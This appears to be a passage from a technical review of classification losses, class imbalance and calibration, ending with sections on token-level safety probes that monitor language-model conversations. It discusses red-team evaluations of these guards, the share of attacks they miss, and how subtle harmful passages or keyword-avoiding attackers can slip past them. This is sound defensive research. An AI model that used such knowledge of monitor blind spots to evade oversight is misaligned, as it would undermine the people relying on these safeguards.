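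For independent features of equal variance, the theorem requires more than 10n ln n + n − 1 features for n examples. With 100 examples, 4,705 features are enough for the solutions to coincide with a probability of at least 98%. In simulations with unequal variances, the solutions coincided under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

Even when different penalties lead to the same solution, that solution can generalize poorly. With equal variances and this many features, its accuracy on new data approaches chance as the problem grows. It generalizes well only if the useful features have sufficiently larger variances than the rest.

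Muthukumar and colleagues also compared classification with regression, where the task is to predict a number instead of its sign. They describe a learned predictor by the fraction S of the true signal that survives in it and the amount C of contamination from irrelevant features. In their model,

regression error = (1 − S)² + C²

classification error = 1/2 − arctan(S/C)/π.

With S = 0.1 and C = 0.01, the regression error is 0.81, not much lower than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Yet only 3.2% of the decisions are wrong, because the classification error depends only on the ratio of S to C. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that for some combinations of feature variances, the classification error tends to 0 while the regression error tends to 1. Their results do not cover kernel methods, whose features can depend on one another in complex ways, or neural networks.

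### Experiments with neural networks

*Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) is the best-known test on neural networks. It compared squared loss with cross-entropy, which is logistic loss extended to any number of classes, on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. Squared loss did as well or better on 22 of the tasks, and its results varied less between random starting points on 21.

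| Task and network | Measure | Squared loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing paraphrases, BERT | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Predicting text, Transformer-XL (enwik8) | Accuracy | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| Transcribing audiobooks, VGG+BLSTM | Word error rate | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Classifying photographs, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Classifying photographs, EfficientNet | Accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

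Most of the differences were small, but squared loss needed some adjustments. Hui and Belkin applied it to the raw scores, without the softmax layer that turns scores into probabilities, and raised the learning rate. For tasks with 1,000 classes, they also raised the correct class's target score from 1 to 30 and multiplied its part of the loss by 15. At a score of 0, these two changes make the gradient on the correct class 450 times as large as under plain squared loss. The results show that squared loss can match cross-entropy on accuracy, but on the 1,000-class tasks Hui and Belkin first changed its gradient weights considerably.

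*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) evaluated conventional language models with both cross-entropy and a measure derived from the Brier score. Across models and stages of training, the two had a correlation of −0.97 (negative because better models have higher Brier-based scores and lower cross-entropy). The two measures therefore rank these models almost identically, but this doesn't show that training on them would produce the same model.

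Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) varied the training objective in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They fine-tuned language models on written solutions with either the usual log loss, −log p, or the smoothed 0-1 loss, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the next token in the solution. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 20.2 before fine-tuning, 22.7 after training with log loss and 36.5 after training with 1 − p. The two objectives nearly tied on medical reasoning, and log loss did better on puzzles unlike anything in the models' earlier training.

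The gradient weights may explain why. A token with probability p has weight 1 − p under log loss and p(1 − p) under the alternative. These weights are similar at p = 0.8 (0.20 and 0.16), but at p = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.0099, so log loss gives the token 100 times the weight. Before fine-tuning, the mathematics model gave the tokens in its training solutions an average probability of 0.81, while the average on the puzzles was about 0.01. Li and colleagues argue that a strong model gains little from copying every unlikely token in a long and possibly noisy solution, while a model with no relevant knowledge needs to learn from those tokens. When they kept log loss but ignored tokens with a probability below 0.2, the average mathematics score rose to 38.2. This is good evidence that the weight on improbable tokens caused most of the difference.

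### The same argument in reinforcement learning

Davis and Recht use similar reasoning to doubt that the choice of objective matters much in training on pass/fail results. With a single question, maximizing any increasing function of the solve rate is the same as maximizing the solve rate. With many questions, these functions still have the same maximum if the model is flexible enough to reach a solve rate of 1 on every question at once. They compare this to hinge and logistic loss on separable data, and see no reason to prefer any other function to the solve rate itself.

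The argument is sound for a model that reaches the global maximum. Davis and Recht acknowledge that the choice of function may affect how training proceeds, and that the best choice will depend on context. So the practical disagreement is about how close real training gets to that maximum.

### Where the conditions fail

Training usually stops long before it reaches the limits in these theorems. Soudry and colleagues found that on separable data the logistic loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only as 1/log t. For a single example whose weight at margin m is about exp(−m), the margin after t steps is roughly log t, so reaching a margin of 5 takes about 150 steps and reaching 10 takes about 22,000. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that developers who want the best language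 model for a given amount of computation typically stop before convergence, although training runs are getting longer. What the model has learned by then depends on which examples had the most weight during training.

If noise gives identical messages conflicting labels, no model can fit them all, and the best score again depends on the penalty. Such conflicts are constant in language modeling because the same opening words can continue in many ways. If every input is distinct, a flexible model can fit the wrong labels too. In the setting of Muthukumar and colleagues, fitting them does little harm because the many unimportant features absorb the noise. Random errors in 20% of the labels reduce the surviving signal to 60% of its previous size but leave the limiting error rates unchanged.

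A model may also be too small for its task. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, considers ordinary consistency irrelevant when training can choose only from a restricted class of models. Suppose ten harmful messages each have one feature x, and the model's score is w × x, where w is its only parameter. Nine messages have x = 1 and one has x = −20. Any positive w catches the nine, and any negative w catches only the one. But all three losses are lowest at a negative w, with hinge loss at −0.05, logistic loss at about −0.06 and squared loss at about −0.03. The unusual message's score changes 20 times as fast with w as each of the others, so it outweighs all nine.

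A model that minimizes any of these three consistent penalties therefore misses nine messages out of ten. The Brier score through a sigmoid never penalizes a message by more than 1, so it approaches its lowest value when w is large and positive, where the model misses only one. But gradient descent from w = 0 would move in the wrong direction and stop near −0.05.

Newer consistency bounds account for the restriction by including a term that Mao and colleagues call the minimizability gap. It is the lowest average loss that any single model in the class can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses that the class can reach on each input separately. In the example, each message has a value of w that gives it a hinge loss of zero, but no single value brings the average below 0.945. The gap is 0.945, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 94.5%. The actual rate is 90%.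 Because smooth penalties all share the square-root rate, Mao and colleagues treat these gaps as the main difference between the penalties' guarantees. They also cite a result by Long and Servedio in which minimizing a consistent loss leaves a constant error rate while minimizing an inconsistent one brings the error close to zero.

If the test data differ from the training data, the worse of two penalties can become the better one. Suppose that after the model's release, nine in ten harmful messages resemble the unusual one. A negative w then catches nine in ten harmful messages, while a positive w catches one in ten. This shift would not affect a model that could set the score for each kind of message separately, because neither kind's best score depends on how common it is. Consistency provides no guarantee for kinds of input that are missing from the training data.

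Shared parameters create similar conflicts in reinforcement learning. Suppose an update would raise the solve rate on one question from 0.5 to 0.8 but lower it on another from 0.2 to 0.05. If the algorithm maximizes the average solve rate, the update improves its objective, which rises from 0.35 to 0.425. The same update worsens the objective if the algorithm maximizes the average logarithm of the solve rate, because the product of the two rates falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The two objectives agree only if the model can improve on one question without getting worse on the other.

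Many uses need the score itself, not only its sign. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier with cross-entropy. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss rose because, as the scores grew, the classifier assigned higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. A developer who tracked only the error rate would miss this change.

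*this-that-model-1.0* (2026) describes a model whose users compare its stated probability with a threshold. Its developers train it on a mixture of cross-entropy and the Brier score. Both are proper scoring rules, and the Brier score limits the penalty for rare, confident errors.

*Beyond Sharpening* (2026) applies the Brier score to the spread of a reasoning model's sampled answers. Suppose that, given the available evidence, one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, while one that splits its samples 60 to 40 is right 52% of the time, so a reward for correct samples favors the first model. The Brier score favors the second model, which averages 0.52 compared with 0.20 for the first (on the version where higher is better). Both models give the same answer most often, but only the second model's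 samples show how uncertain that answer is.

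## What makes a classifier neglect a rare class?

As the mammography example showed, a classifier can miss a rare class because of its decision threshold or because it has learned the class poorly. Many remedies act on both problems at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### Thresholds and error costs

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. One phrase occurs in half of the harmful messages and in 1% of the harmless ones, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The phrase then appears in 50 harmful and 99 harmless messages, so a message that contains it has a 34% chance of being harmful. For the other messages, the chance is 0.5%. A model that outputs these probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags nothing. When a class makes up 1% of the data, a feature must be more than 99 times as common in that class as in the rest to push the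 probability above 0.5.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, never flagging is the right decision, because it causes 100 errors, while flagging the phrase causes 149 (50 misses and 99 false alarms). But if a miss is 10 times as bad and gets 10 times the weight, flagging the phrase lowers the weighted total from 1,000 to 599. As in the earlier moderator example, the best threshold is the weight of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two weights, here 1/11, or about 0.09.

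Researchers who study rare classes often measure the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. With 100 rare examples and 9,900 common ones, each miss adds 1/100 to the rare class's error rate, and each false alarm adds 1/9,900 to the common class's. A miss therefore counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and the best threshold is 0.01, the rare class's share of the data. An ordinary classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will do badly on this measure even if it has learned everything it could.

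Class weights apply the same correction during training. Under logistic loss, the best score without weights is the log-odds, and multiplying the loss on every harmful message by w adds log w to it. With w = 99, the score rises by 4.6 and the phrase's predicted probability goes from 0.34 to 0.98. At a threshold of 0.5, this model makes the same decisions as the unweighted model at 0.01, but its predicted probabilities of harm are much too high.

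### Why class weights fade

This equivalence holds when conflicting labels keep the best scores finite. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested networks that could fit all their training data. They trained them to distinguish 5,000 images of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

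The shape of logistic loss explains the fading. Suppose the score is a × x + b, with one rare example at x = 1 and one common example at x = −1, so that their margins are a + b and a − b. At large margins, logistic loss gives an example a gradient weight of about exp(−m). The pushes on b balance when

w × exp(−(a + b)) = exp(−(a − b)),

so b = (log w)/2, which is 2.3 for w = 99. The decision boundary is where the score is zero, at x = −b/a. It lies at −0.23 when a is 10 and at −0.11 when a is 20. Because no finite scores minimize the loss, a keeps growing and the boundary returns to the midpoint, where it would be without weights. The rare example's margin stays 4.6 larger than the common one's, but this difference becomes negligible as both margins grow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of this effect.

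The effect of class weights can take far longer to fade than a normal training run lasts. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4. Class weights can therefore still matter in ordinary fine-tuning, but their effect depends on when training stops.

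The weights' effect also depends on regularization. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. The example would suggest this, because the penalty keeps *a* from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the parameters' size and did not restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on the L2 penalty would make a developer control the balance between classes through a setting meant for something else.

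### Losses with heavier tails

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the exponential tail of logistic loss. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the margin:

loss = 1/(m − (β − 1))^α for m ≥ β,

with a conventional loss, such as scaled logistic loss, below β. If α and β are both 1, the loss above a margin of 1 is 1/m and the gradient weight is 1/m². An example at a margin of 10 has a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.000045 under logistic loss.

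In the two-example model, the rare example's margin u and the common example's margin v grow at rates proportional to w/u² and 1/v², so u/v approaches the cube root of w. With w = 99, the rare example's margin becomes 4.6 times the common one's, rather than exceeding it by 4.6. The boundary then settles at x = −0.64 and stays there however long training continues.

The cube root also helps explain why, for linear models with α = 1, weights close to the cube of the imbalance give a low error rate. Wang and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions about the data. For an imbalance of 10:1, the weight would be about 1,000.

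In one experiment, networks were trained on ten times as many cat images as dog images and tested on 1,000 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Class weights | Cross-entropy | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| 10:1 | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| About 32:1 | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| 10:1, with early stopping | 62.5% | 63.4% |

The heavier tail made the weights effective in networks that fit all their training data. But a developer who can stop training early may not need a new loss, because early stopping with ordinary cross-entropy achieved almost as much. On a second data set, of faces, it gave 84.9%, compared with 82.7% for the heavier tail at full training length.

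### Required margins for rare classes

A developer can also require rare examples to have larger margins. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, subtract a class-dependent amount Δ from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy. For two classes, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(m − Δ))), with Δ = C/n^(1/4),

where n is the number of training examples in the class and C is a constant. With 9,900 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, the harmful class's Δ is 3.2 times as large.

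The fourth root comes from a bound on each class's test error. The bound is proportional to 1/(margin × √n), where n is the number of training examples in that class. Moving the decision boundary widens one class's margin and narrows the other's by the same amount. The sum of the two bounds is lowest when each class's margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4).

Cao and colleagues tested the method on movie reviews after removing 90% of the negative ones from the training set. An ordinary classifier misclassified 70.8% of negative reviews. Class weights reduced this to 42.1%, and the new loss, combined with class weights late in training, reduced it to 30.8%. With this combination, the error on positive reviews rose from 2.9% to 4.9%.

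The weights were delayed because networks that used them from the start learned worse internal features. In one test with 100 image classes, half of them with a hundredth as many examples as the others, a common weighting scheme raised the balanced error from 61.5% to 78.7%. The new loss with delayed weights lowered it from 61.5% to 54.6%.

### Logit adjustment

Menon and colleagues proposed a correction that uses only the class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given an input is proportional to the class's frequency times how typical the input is of that class. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the correction from this: subtracting the logarithm of the frequency from each class's score removes the effect of the imbalance. The classifier then chooses the class with the highest value of

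score − τ × log(class frequency),

where τ is usually 1. In the message example, this raises the harmful class's score by 4.6 relative to the harmless class's, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.01. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applies the method to a data set with 6,472 images of the most common snake species and 5 of the rarest. With τ = 1, the rarest species gains 7.2 on the most common one.

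The alternative is to add τ × log(class frequency) to the scores during training and leave it out afterwards. A harmful message at a margin of 0 then has a gradient weight of 0.99, and a harmless one has a weight of 0.01. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) notes that the same holds for many classes, so when two examples have the same score, the one from the rarer class gets the larger gradient.

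*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) compares several methods on an image-recognition task with many classes. It reports recall, the percentage of a class's test images that the network recognizes.

| Method | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.5 | 18.3 | 3.5 |
| Focal loss | 39.4 | 18.2 | 4.7 |
| Required margins (Cao and colleagues) | 36.4 | 16.1 | 5.1 |
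| Logit adjustment after training | 36.1 | 28.5 | 17.9 |
| Logit adjustment during training | 36.7 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Generalised Balanced Softmax | 34.2 | 29.4 | 24.2 |

Adjusting the scores after training raised recall on rare classes from 3.5% to 17.9%, even though it doesn't change the network. Adjusting them during training added less than a point. Much of the neglect therefore came from the decision rule. Recall on rare classes was still only half that on common ones, so the network had also learned the rare classes less well. Focal loss barely helped, perhaps because it gives more weight to hard examples of every class.

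Logit adjustment assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) questions this for rare classes, because a few examples may not show how varied a class is. Developers can also correct for class imbalance twice by mistake. In *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), logit adjustment gave 26.1% accuracy on rare classes and 47.2% overall. Adding class-balanced sampling raised rare-class accuracy to 31.4% but lowered overall accuracy to 45.0%, because accuracy on common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%.

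In principle, the effect of these shifts also fades, because at large margins, requiring an extra margin of Δ is equivalent to multiplying the example's weight by exp(Δ). Wang and colleagues therefore argue that such corrections are ineffective without regularization or early stopping. But in their test on cats and dogs, logit adjustment with a tuned τ reached 66.9% without early stopping or strong regularization, close to the 67.3% they got with their own tuned loss. The theoretical limit may be too far off to matter in such cases. Cao and colleagues also rescale the network's last layer, which limits how large the scores can become, so the required margins stay large relative to the scores.

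### Gradient starvation

A model can also neglect a rare feature within a class. Suppose every harmful message in the training set contains an obvious keyword, and 10% also contain a subtler sign of harm. The model's score for a harmful message is a, plus b if the subtler sign is present. Both a and b start at zero, so every harmful message starts with a logistic weight of 0.5. By the time a reaches 5, each message's weight is below 0.007, so the gradient that would increase b is close to zero.

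With a small step size, b is only about 0.4 when a reaches 5. Without the keyword, b would have reached about 2.6 in the same time. An attacker who avoids the keyword would face a model that has barely learned the other sign. Class weights don't solve this because they apply equally to all harmful messages. Focal loss could make it worse because its weight at a margin of 5 is less than one millionth.

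*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and proved that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones in a simplified network. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it with two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both coordinates to tell them apart. After a small shift let the horizontal coordinate alone separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

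### Tests on log anomalies and breast screening

In some applications, a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) studies classifiers that detect anomalies in the logs of large computer systems. A false alarm wastes an operator's time, but a missed anomaly goes unnoticed, especially if the classifier labels it normal with high confidence. The paper measures the average confidence of wrong predictions, which can't fall below 0.5 for a classifier that picks the more likely of two classes.

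In one comparison of remedies for class imbalance, the classifier's average confidence in its wrong predictions was 0.996 with ordinary training. Class weights reduced it to 0.718 and also lowered the calibration error and the Brier score. Focal loss helped less, and three forms of resampling made little difference. For a single missed anomaly, a fall in confidence from 0.996 to 0.718 is a drop of 4.6 in log-odds, which a class weight of about 98 would produce. Part of the fall in the average may also come from a change in which errors occur, since class weights turn some confident misses into correct detections and create new false alarms near the threshold.

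Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, compared loss functions for a classifier that dismisses breast-screening cases so that radiologists don't have to read them. They used a Canadian data set of 5,997 cases, 2.5% of them cancers, and the RSNA data set of 11,913 cases, 4.1% of them cancers. They kept the image-processing network fixed and trained only the final layer, using batches in which a quarter of the images showed cancer.

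They set each dismissal threshold on a fifth of the cases, choosing a value that kept at least 98% or 95% of the cancers above it instead of using 0.5. They then measured how many of the remaining cases the classifier could dismiss.

| Training loss | Canadian, 98% | Canadian, 95% | RSNA, 98% | RSNA, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | missed target | missed target | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| With Brier score added | 12.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 13.4% |
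| With focal loss added | 10.9% | 16.4% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| With focal loss and a fixed-threshold penalty | 15.5% | 18.6% | 9.9% | 17.1% |
| With focal loss and an updated-threshold penalty | 19.7% | 21.7% | 14.3% | 19.7% |

On both data sets, the Brier score did better at the stricter target and focal loss did better at the looser one. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Brier score had a tenth of cross-entropy's weight in the combined loss, while focal loss had equal weight. The best results came from an extra penalty on cancer images that scored below, or just above, the dismissal threshold. The researchers recalculated this threshold before each pass through the data.

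All the classifiers ranked cases about equally well. Their AUROC, the chance that a random cancer case scores higher than a random cancer-free one, was between 0.71 and 0.73. The choice of loss function seems to have mattered mainly for the lowest-scoring cancers. But only 30 Canadian cancer cases were available for setting the thresholds, so a single case determined the threshold for the 98% target.

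There is less evidence on large language models. In *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners*, Wu, Dwivedi and Leskovec (2025) built classifiers on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One task was to predict whether a user of a question-and-answer site would remain active, and 5% of its training examples were positive. They found that on such unbalanced tasks, the models usually had high accuracy but a low AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the classification threshold, so the low scores mean these models had learned the rare class poorly. With focal loss, they reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the user-activity task, but their system included several other new components, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

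### Mislabeled examples

Rare classes are especially vulnerable to labeling errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and reviewers mislabel 1% of each class. They mark 99 harmless messages as harmful and 1 harmful message as harmless, so half of the 198 "harmful" labels are wrong. A class weight multiplies the loss on the correct and incorrect "harmful" labels by the same factor.

Favoring hard examples is even riskier. If the model has learned to give the truly harmful messages a margin of 3, messages mislabeled as harmful may have a margin of about −3. The mislabeled messages would then supply 95% of the gradient weight from "harmful" labels under logistic loss, and 99.97% under focal loss.

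Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels on their cat and dog images and found that class weights still had little effect in the end, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. Cao and colleagues cite a method that reduces the weight of examples with very small or very large gradients, on the grounds that those with very large gradients are often outliers. The fine-tuning experiments of Li, Qiu and colleagues support this only for models with prior knowledge of the subject.

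## What does a safety guard learn from one label per conversation?

A guard that checks an answer as it is generated must score every token, but its training data usually has just one label per conversation. Developers have dealt with this mismatch by changing the loss, the labels or both.

False alarms make the task harder, because a single one blocks an answer. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of those while flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, it stops nine or ten harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones. Even that 0.1% rate is hard to reach for a guard that scores every token. If answers were 1,000 tokens long and errors on different tokens were independent, the guard could raise only one false alarm per million tokens.

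Labels for individual tokens would remove the mismatch, but they are hard to obtain. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two automatic methods. One marks a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored model give it very different probabilities. The other asks a language model to make a harmful answer harmless by deleting words, and marks the deleted words. The researchers checked the results by hand, found neither method reliable, and settled on a rule based on parts of speech.

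### Two conversations with the same opening

Cunningham and colleagues pointed out that when two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, logistic loss pulls the guard's predicted probability of harm on the opening toward 0.5. The opening is identical in both, so the guard must give it the same probability, p. The conversation labeled harmful pushes the score up with a weight of 1 − p, and the other pushes it down with a weight of p, so the pushes balance only at 0.5. If one in ten training conversations with this opening turned harmful, they would balance at 0.1.

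Logistic loss is proper, so 0.5 is the correct probability that a conversation with this opening will turn harmful. But a guard that can block an answer at any token needs to detect whether the text so far is harmful.

The opening can also dominate the gradient. Suppose the harmful conversation has 100 harmless tokens with a score of −4, followed by 10 harmful tokens with a score of 2. These are good scores, since only the harmful tokens are above zero. Yet the harmless tokens have a total gradient weight of 98.2 and the harmful ones 1.2, so almost 99% of the weight goes toward raising the scores of harmless text.

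### Averaged scores and weighted losses

The guard in this work is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes its score directly from the language model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues changed its training in two ways.

They first replaced each token's score with the average over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4, so the spike no longer triggers an alarm at a threshold of zero. Averaging also delays the alarm slightly. When the scores jump from −2 to 3 and stay there, the average takes seven tokens to rise above zero. In use, the guard computes an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

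The second change was to weight the loss at each position by the guard's current score there:

loss = Σ w(t) × ℓ(y, z(t)), with w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(k)/τ).

Here z(t) is the averaged score at position t, ℓ is the logistic loss for the conversation's label y, and the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax. A very high temperature τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used τ = 1.

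If we treat the scores in the example as already averaged, the 100 harmless positions now have only 2.4% of the weight, and their share of the upward push falls from 99% to 17%. In a harmless conversation, the same formula concentrates training on the worst false alarm. If 109 positions score −4 and one scores 3, that one gets 91% of the weight, and training pushes it down about 100 times as hard as it would if all positions had equal weight. This suits a guard that decides whether to block an answer by its highest score. Weighting scores by size regardless of sign would not work, because it would penalize the guard for confidently scoring the opening as harmless.

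The remedy depends on the guard first finding the harmful part. At the start of training all scores are similar, so the weights are nearly equal and the loss behaves like ordinary logistic loss. The pushes on the shared opening then roughly cancel, while the harmful tokens appear in only one of the conversations and can rise. Suppose the harmless conversation also has 110 positions, all with the same score as the opening. If the harmful tokens have reached a score of only 2, the opening settles at a probability of about 0.27. Once they pass about 2.4, the downward push on the opening is always stronger, and its probability falls toward zero. (This calculation treats the weights as constants.)

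Earlier probes by McKenzie and colleagues use a softmax to combine the token scores into one weighted average and compute a single loss from it, so they give one judgment on a finished text. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the softmax to weight the losses at each position, which trains each position's score to work as a judgment on its own.

They also tested the cumulative maximum, which replaces the probability at each position with the highest one so far. This matches how a guard operates, since blocking an answer at one token also blocks everything after it. But the gradient reaches only the token with the maximum. If a harmless word has the highest score in a harmful conversation, training raises that word's score instead of the harmful passage's. An annealed version starts with each position's own probability and gradually shifts to the maximum. Halfway through training, a position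 with a probability of 0.1 after an earlier peak of 0.9 counts as 0.5 and still receives some gradient.

Cunningham and colleagues compared these losses by training probes on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's language models. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to get past the safeguards, none of whom had contributed training data. They set each probe's threshold to allow refusals on 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats.

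The probe with neither averaging nor weighting missed the most attacks. Each change helped on its own, and combining them worked best, better than either version of the cumulative maximum. The best probe, which read all of the model's layers, missed about 1.4% of attacks. Much longer averaging windows made the results worse. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate fine-tuned classifiers did, a weakness that doesn't show up when the threshold is set on everyday chats.

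### Harm that scores low from the start

The softmax reverses logistic loss's tendency to give the most weight to the examples a model gets most wrong. In a harmful conversation, ordinary logistic loss gives a token a gradient weight of 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm the guard assigns to it. With τ = 1, the softmax multiplies this weight by a factor proportional to exp(z), where z is the token's logit. Because exp(z) × (1 − p) = p, each token's weight within a conversation is proportional to p.

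This is right for the harmless opening, but the loss also gives little weight to a harmful passage that the guard fails to recognize. Suppose a conversation contains an obvious harmful passage with a score of 2 and an equally long, subtler one with a score of −4. Ordinary logistic loss pushes the subtle passage's score up about 8 times as hard as the obvious one's, while the softmax-weighted loss pushes the obvious passage's score up about 49 times as hard as the subtle one's.

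The effect can be worse if the training program also computes gradients through the weights. Lowering the score of a high-loss position shifts weight to positions with smaller losses, which reduces the total loss. In this example, that indirect effect is about four times as strong as the direct upward push, so training would lower the subtle passage's score further. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by treating the weights as constants.

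A subtle sign of harm is less of a problem when it occurs alone. If every position in a harmful conversation scores −4, the weights are equal and still add up to 1, so the conversation produces a strong upward push, spread over its harmless and harmful tokens alike. The risk is greater when a subtle sign usually appears in training next to an obvious one, because the guard may then barely learn the subtle sign, as in gradient starvation. The ablation measures only the overall share of attacks that succeed, so it does not separate out such cases.

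Relying on a few high scores can cause false alarms too. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that softmax weighting makes probes react to technical terms common in both harmful requests and legitimate research. Cunningham and Wei worked on both this paper and the original probe. The original probe's training data already included many harmless technical conversations, so He and colleagues conclude that the loss is part of the cause.

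Their alternative averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and applies logistic loss to that average. They also penalize uneven scores in harmless conversations. The comparison below, on chemical-weapons data, gives means and standard deviations, in percent, for a version of AUROC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates.

| Training objective | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
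|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 73.5 ± 1.0 | 76.4 ± 0.2 |
| Top eight windows | 81.0 ± 2.8 | 75.5 ± 0.9 | 77.6 ± 1.2 |
| Top eight, with penalty for uneven scores | 81.7 ± 2.6 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.9 |

All three models show gains, but the gains are small, and on Llama 3.1 they are no larger than the variation between runs. The method is also less strict than it sounds, because neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token raises 16 windows at once and can fill all eight places. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still does worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms.

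### Labels for parts of a conversation

Alfano and colleagues, at Reflection AI, changed the labels as well. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request or an action, and labeled the chunks by working through a fixed set of policy questions. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the chunk stayed unlabeled. This produced about a million labeled chunks from 52,387 conversations. The loss applies the softmax within each chunk, so an obvious passage in one chunk cannot take weight away from a subtle passage in another.

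They then trained pairs of probes that both used softmax weighting and differed only in their labels. They scored the probes by partial AUROC over false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the lowest of three learning rates, the probe with chunk labels scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests and 0.863 at picking out harmful assistance, while the probe with one label per conversation scored 0.641 and 0.614. But the probe with one label per conversation was slightly better at ranking whole conversations, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The pattern was the same at the other two learning rates.

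With one label per conversation, the guard learned which conversations contained harm but was poor at locating the harm within them, even with softmax weighting. This is the most direct evidence on what such labels teach. The comparison somewhat favors chunk labels, because the test labels came from the same automatic process as the training labels.

Chunk labels did not fully solve the timing problem. With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the final probe raised its first alarm within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful conversations, late in 795, early in 279 and never in 168. It also flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. When the researchers read some of these supposed false alarms, many appeared to contain harm that the labeling had missed.

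### Can a guard's confidence be trusted?

A guard that only compares its score with a threshold does not need calibrated probabilities, and softmax weighting is not designed to produce them. But some operators also use the guard's confidence to decide which cases to send to human reviewers, who may then never see a confident mistake.

Most guards built from language models read a prompt or an answer and predict a single verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) attribute guards' overconfidence and reliance on a few telltale words to this objective. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first under the label "unsafe" and then under "safe". Its score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The averages below cover seven test sets, and lower values are better.

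| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.2577 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

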